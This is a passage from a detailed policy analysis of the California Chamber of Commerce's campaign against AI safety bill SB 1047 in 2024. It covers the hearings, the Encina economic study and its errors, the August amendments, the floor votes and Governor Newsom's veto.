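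Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked whether the public should rely on voluntary promises when the possible harms were catastrophic. Stoica said that legislators were trying to regulate hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund research and publish good benchmarks first. He said competition would then push companies to do well on them, and the state could make the tests compulsory if companies refused. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that large companies had already disbanded or lost safety teams, so their promises were a weak safeguard. Of the opponents who testified at the two hearings, Stoica came closest to proposing an alternative, which would have postponed any mandate.

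Patterson, who also sat on this committee, agreed that companies should test their models but thought the penalties might be too heavy for tests that nobody had yet tried. He wondered whether the state could begin with testing and reporting. Bennett did not take up the idea. Wiener answered that the Attorney General had limited staff and would sue only in extreme cases. The committee passed the bill 9 to 1, and the no vote was the first against it in any committee.

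### The article of 9 August

The bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file on 7 August. Two days later, CalChamber published an article about new opponents of the bill from outside the business community. The article's summary of the bill was out of date. According to the article, developers had to make a positive safety determination before training, a requirement that Wiener had dropped in April. The article also placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology and criticised a duty to predict whether customers would "deploy" a covered model, but the June amendments had changed both provisions.

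CalChamber had copied the summary almost word for word from its early July status report, including the misprint "preview" where it evidently meant "purview". Daylami, CalChamber's lobbyist, had described the bill's new structure to legislators in June and so knew that the text had changed, but the summary CalChamber gave its members still described the old version.

The new opponents were more influential. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", had written in *Fortune* that the bill was "well-meaning" but would harm universities, the public sector and small companies. She feared that programmers would avoid open models if someone could later delete them with a kill switch. The June amendments had largely addressed that fear. Her broader worry had more substance, because a company might still decide not to publish a model if it had to guard against what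 strangers did with it.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, told Wiener that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. She also objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. CalChamber was poorly placed to make that second argument, because its July status report marked "Oppose" against a bill requiring assessments of automated decision tools for discrimination and another requiring large platforms to block election deepfakes.

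The third group was academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. They expected the bill to discourage open releases that their research depended on, and they called AI risk forecasting unscientific. Their support helped CalChamber because Wiener and the sponsors had presented the bill as a check on a few large companies. Academics who relied on open models had a different interest from those companies but raised much the same objection about open source.

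### The Encina study

On 12 August, three days before the committee was due to decide which bills would leave the suspense file, the consultancy Encina Advisors completed a six-page study of the bill, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024). The study opens with the conclusion that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. It next finds that the potential loss is difficult to quantify because the industry is so new.

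Encina's study did not estimate how many companies the bill would cover, what compliance would cost them or how many would leave the state at a given cost. Most of its figures describe the size of the industry or of a broader category.

| Figure | What it measures | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies | Companies based in California, from a *Forbes* list | No count of those the bill would cover |
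| $27.4 billion in start-up funding in 2023 | Investment in the Bay Area, 52.6% of the world total | No estimate of how much would leave |
| 59% of US job postings in AI | Postings by Bay Area companies | Another source in the study gives 15.31% for all of California |
| 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in wages | Research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology | Includes a great deal of work outside AI |
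| $17.6 billion in capital gains tax in 2023, up from $7.6 billion ten years earlier | All such tax paid in California | AI companies produced only "a portion" of it |

Encina reported a 32 percent rise in capital gains tax, but the actual rise was about 132 percent. The mistake weakened Encina's own case, so it looks like carelessness rather than bias. The wage figures are more misleading because they cover a research category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic but also laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. Encina called this category "one AI-related industry" and calculated that its workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax, as a measure of what California might lose.

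Encina linked the bill to departures by pointing to uncertainty about its terms. It cited a question-and-answer article in which Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had registered its opposition at the July hearing, asked whether the $100 million threshold included researchers' salaries and the cost of data. The bill already specified that the threshold counted only computing power, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

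A better argument would have been that the $100 million threshold did not protect every start-up, despite what Wiener and the committee's staff said. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations became a covered developer whatever it had spent. Encina's point about larger companies was also sounder. Researchers had found ways around the safeguards of several leading models, which might make it hard for a developer to conclude that no unreasonable risk remained. That was a reason to expect delayed or cancelled releases, but it fell well short of showing that the industry would leave.

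Encina could estimate a bill's effects when it had something to count. CalChamber's *California Bill Restricting Self-Checkout Lanes Could Raise Business Costs by Half-Billion Dollars* (2024) reports Encina's forecast that another bill, SB 1446, could require about 10,200 extra cashiers and cost grocers at least $497.1 million a year. Encina did that work for the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with CalChamber. The foundation also published the SB 1047 study, and describes its research as "accurate, impartial and objective". It probably commissioned this study too, but the study lists no client or funder, so who paid for it is unconfirmed.

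CalChamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses* describes Encina's earlier estimates of job losses from bills that CalChamber had labelled "job killers". SB 1047 never carried that label. The only AI bill on CalChamber's *2024 Job Killer List* (2024) is SB 1154, on pricing algorithms. The list includes bills that lost the label after amendments, so CalChamber is unlikely to have applied it to SB 1047 and then withdrawn it. After the session, CalChamber's president wrote in *CalChamber and Strategic Partners Secure Big Wins for Business* (Barrera, 2024) that only one of that year's 18 job killers, SB 399, had reached the governor. SB 1047 also reached him, so it was not one of the 18.

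CalChamber publicised the study on 21 August in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. The article repeats the 32 percent error and presents the tax and wage figures as a glimpse of the "potential fallout" if the companies left. It omits Encina's admission that the loss was hard to quantify. The study was also out of date by then, because the Appropriations Committee had released the bill with further amendments on 15 August.

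## The August amendments, the floor votes and the veto request

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August to release SB 1047 from its suspense file. *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate* (Gillmore, 2024) reports that the committee's staff expected the bill to cost the state up to $10 million a year, plus an uncertain amount for litigation. At $10 million a year, the total would within a few years have reached the "tens of millions" that CalChamber's coalition predicted in May.

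Wiener's office announced five main changes to the bill that day. The Assembly amended the text on 19 August and, for the last time, on 22 August. Both houses passed this final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and CalChamber opposed it in its last two letters.

In a post on 16 August quoted by the technology news site Maginative, Wiener credited the changes to feedback from AI developers, start-ups and academics. One of those developers, Anthropic, had told him in July that it could not support the bill unless he made the rules less rigid and burdensome. Wiener told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that he "would not agree to amendments that would make it weak".

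### What Wiener changed

Developers still had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, but no longer under penalty of perjury. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying. But the final text set no separate fine for a developer's false statement, so if the statement caused no harm and threatened none, the Attorney General could apparently seek little more than a court order.

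Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division but kept some of its functions. The existing Government Operations Agency would update the computing thresholds every year from 2027 and write rules for auditors. The bill would still create the Board of Frontier Models, originally meant to oversee the Division, but the board would have nine members instead of five and would have to approve the agency's new thresholds.

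The most legally significant amendment changed the standard of conduct. Under the June text, a developer's safety protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required the developer to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed such a risk. Courts use much the same test in negligence cases, which asks how a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have behaved. A developer could therefore meet the standard even if its model caused harm. Courts would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

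A separate, stricter clause still banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It did not specify whether a careful developer that misjudged the risk would break the law. This would have been a good objection, but CalChamber did not mention it in its floor alert or veto request.

Wiener also limited the enforcement allowed before harm occurred. Apart from breaches of the whistleblower rules, developers would face fines only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop any violation and could seek fines from operators of computing clusters without proving harm. The news report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* therefore overstated the change when it said companies would be liable only when a violation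 caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The penalty clause also covered harm less severe than critical harm, although the blogger thezvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would pay fines only if their carelessness led to critical harm.

In the last of the five changes, Wiener kept the June threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, but added a second condition, a computing cost above $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, already above the new minimum. The minimum therefore protected future start-ups more than existing ones, because it would have made no difference until computing prices fell by two-thirds or the agency lowered the computing threshold.

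The $10 million figure also appears in the definition of a derivative model. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy below the computing threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded many cheaply modified copies, which was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill was meant to leave the original developer responsible for them.

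The final text was stricter than the June version in some ways. It moved the start of annual outside audits from 2028 to 2026, although it no longer required developers to get an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

### The floor alert of 23 August

CalChamber sent its *Floor Alert* to members of the Assembly the day after the last amendments. The *Floor Alert* granted that recent amendments had "touched on certain concerns", naming the perjury clause and the timing of training. But it argued that they left most of the bill's core problems in place and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. This was a harder position than in April, when Daylami told senators that the main concerns were about workability, which amendments can improve.

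The table compares its main objections with the final text. The third column covers the floor alert and the veto request of 6 September, which reuses much of the alert's wording.

| Objection | Final text | CalChamber's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability for perjury | No perjury clause | Conceded, as a minor point | Met |
| Judging a model's safety before training it | Risk assessment comes before use or release, but the protocol still comes before training | Conceded in August, not mentioned in September | Partly met |
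| Liability for other people's misuse | Developers must take reasonable care, including over derivatives | Developers are "automatically liable" | Partly met |
| Heavy fines | Same percentages, but based on computing costs alone and usually only after harm or an imminent threat | "Significant liability risks" | Partly met |
| Full shutdown | Covers only models and copies that the developer controls | Still an unreasonable "kill switch" | Partly met |
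| Know-your-customer duty | Remains, but operators may accept corporate contact details in place of personal ones | Quotes superseded wording | Partly met |
| A powerful new state regulator | Division removed, Board kept | No comment | Partly met |
| Confidential documents in state hands | Developers keep the full versions and show them to the Attorney General on request | No comment | Met |
| Size as a measure of risk | Computing power and cost still decide which models the bill covers | The bill "continues to fixate" on them | Unmet |
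| Regulation belongs at federal level | Developers must consider federal guidance, but the state law remains | A national approach is needed | Unmet |

In May, the coalition had proposed that companies keep confidential documents themselves, and the final text largely adopted the idea. It required developers to publish copies of their protocols and audit reports but let them redact trade secrets, and it barred the state from releasing the full versions under its public records law.

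CalChamber's strongest claim was that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" caused by a model built on theirs, whatever other people did to it. CalChamber also repeated Bennett's engine comparison from the July hearing. Neither fitted the final text. The Attorney General had to prove a violation, and harm alone was not one. The definition of critical harm also excluded harm that the original model had not materially enabled and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In September, CalChamber wrote that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", but the bill's reasonable care test made liability depend on culpability.

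CalChamber's example was stronger than its general claim. In the example, a third party fine-tuned a model on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons data that the original developer had never used. Under the final text, the original developer's liability depended largely on its own precautions. A developer that had tested what such fine-tuning could do and added sensible safeguards would have had a strong defence, but one that had published the weights knowing that anyone could cheaply fine-tune the model to give weapons advice might well have been liable.

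That possibility mattered most to open-source developers. The final text also voided any contract that passed the developer's liability on to users, so a developer could not use a licence to protect itself. CalChamber was right that this might deter some companies from publishing their largest models, but it went too far in claiming that the bill ruled out open release.

CalChamber also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to proceed with a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility of critical harm. Under the bill it could, because the bill banned only unreasonable risks and, like the June text, did not require certainty. But the bill did not specify how small a risk of mass casualties had to be to count as reasonable. Developers would have had to wait for guidance or a court case to find out, so the complaint about vagueness was still partly valid.

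The objection about phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) was much weaker. CalChamber wrote that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include "automated phishing campaigns", but the definition did not mention phishing and still required mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Ordinary phishing would have fallen far short of that, though a campaign could have qualified if it did that much harm by shutting down a power grid, or if an autonomous model used it to steal $500 million.

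CalChamber quoted the bill as requiring operators of computing clusters to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". The final text says "train", not "deploy". The Assembly had made that change in June, two months before CalChamber quoted the old wording. The error was small, because operators still had to collect customers' details and judge their intentions, but it appeared as a direct quotation in a notice asking members to vote on the new text.

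In the alert, CalChamber criticised the bill for defining covered models by computing power and cost "rather than capability". This was accurate, but it was hard to reconcile with CalChamber's earlier position. The March text had included a capability test based on benchmarks, and the coalition had objected to that test as too uncertain.

### The floor votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, with 15 members not voting, according to the California Legislature's record of actions. Early reports gave the vote as 41 to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024) and 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*).

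The 41 to 9 count was probably an early one, since Assembly members can add their votes after the result is clear. A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly, which would explain why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* describes the bill as having "squeaked by". Some members may have waited to vote until their votes could no longer change the result. Irwin, Hoover and Patterson, who had questioned the bill or looked for alternatives in committee, were not among the 48 ayes.

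The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by an official count of 30 to 9. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gives the vote as 29 to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition had grown even though the bill had become easier on developers.

CalChamber was not solely responsible for that growth, because prominent Democrats had also opposed the bill over the summer. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called it "more harmful than helpful", as the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reports. Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, warned Newsom that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Pelosi's criticism probably influenced Democratic legislators more than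 a business lobby's did, and CalChamber quoted her in both the alert and the veto request.

After the votes, Wiener called the bill a "light touch" measure that would write into law what the largest AI companies had already promised. But CalChamber cited those same promises, made to the White House, as evidence that the federal approach was working.

### The veto request of 6 September

CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill three days before it formally reached him. Daylami signed the letter on behalf of CalChamber and thirteen other organisations, including the National Venture Capital Association, the technology lobby TechNet and the San Diego and Los Angeles chambers of commerce. The last Senate analysis had listed the Los Angeles chamber as both a supporter and an opponent, and its signature on the letter suggests that the listing as a supporter was wrong.

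CalChamber now conceded less than it had in August, although the bill's text had not changed in the meantime. It wrote that amendments had touched on issues "at the edges of the bill" and gave only perjury as an example, leaving out the timing of training. It also repeated the outdated quotation about deploying a covered model.

In May, CalChamber had put the cost of running the programme at tens of millions of dollars. It now used the same figure for lost tax revenue, but gave no calculation and did not cite the Encina study, which it had publicised two weeks earlier. It also wrote that California was home to 35 of the 50 leading AI companies, whereas Encina had counted 32.

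CalChamber also quoted Newsom's own warning, made at a Berkeley event in May, against over-regulating or chasing "a shiny object", and wrote that SB 1047 was exactly that kind of bill. It argued that the bill regulated a technology that did not yet exist and addressed threats that did not appear imminent. It urged Newsom not to rush because of the coming presidential election, since California could still act the following year whatever the result.

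In the most significant passage, CalChamber wrote that it "would even support doing something similar in California" through an executive order or a bill the next year, perhaps building on new standards from the federal AI Safety Institute. "Something similar" referred to President Biden's and Newsom's executive orders and the White House's voluntary commitments, so CalChamber was offering to support a much lighter measure than SB 1047. It made the offer after the Legislature had passed the bill, when Wiener could no longer amend it in return for CalChamber's support.

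### The veto and CalChamber's response

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with CalChamber most clearly about model size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This was close to CalChamber's view that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

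The argument that small models can also be dangerous could support regulating more models, which CalChamber was not asking for. Newsom had a stronger argument when he asked for rules that could keep up with the technology, although the bill did let the state update its computing thresholds every year.

He was less accurate when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties concerned critical harms rather than everyday functions, though a developer had to meet them for the whole model even if customers used it only for harmless tasks.

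Newsom's veto message largely omits the objections to which CalChamber had given the most space. He did not criticise the bill's liability rules, its know-your-customer duty or the full-shutdown requirement, and he did not mention open-source models. The message is therefore poor evidence that CalChamber's detailed case against the text persuaded him. He did object to the bill's focus on model size, but many other opponents had also made that argument.

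Newsom rejected CalChamber's position that AI safety, as a global issue, called for a federal solution. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, so long as it rested on evidence and science. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, and added that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

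CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, a chapter in its annual guide to business issues published in January 2025, describes the bill as "a moving target" that was hard to analyse. That was a fair complaint, since the bill had ten amended versions in about five months. But CalChamber also wrote that its major concerns, including those about open source and full shutdowns, had "remained unaddressed". This was harsher than its floor alert and did not fit the June change on downloaded copies. The chapter also repeats the claim about phishing and still quotes the wording about deploying a covered model, which the Assembly had changed seven months earlier.

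CalChamber reprinted most of Newsom's message, including his defence of state action, and promised to take part in the expert working group he had set up to develop workable safeguards. It also clarified its September offer, saying it would support "reasonable safety frameworks" that did not regulate AI models themselves, or voluntary commitments through an executive order or a bill. These terms excluded even a carefully drafted law like SB 1047, because it would impose mandatory rules on the models.

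Wiener's next AI safety bill, SB 53 of 2025, relied mainly on disclosure and capped fines at $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists CalChamber's position as "oppose unless amended", a label CalChamber had never used for SB 1047. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after SB 53's latest amendments.
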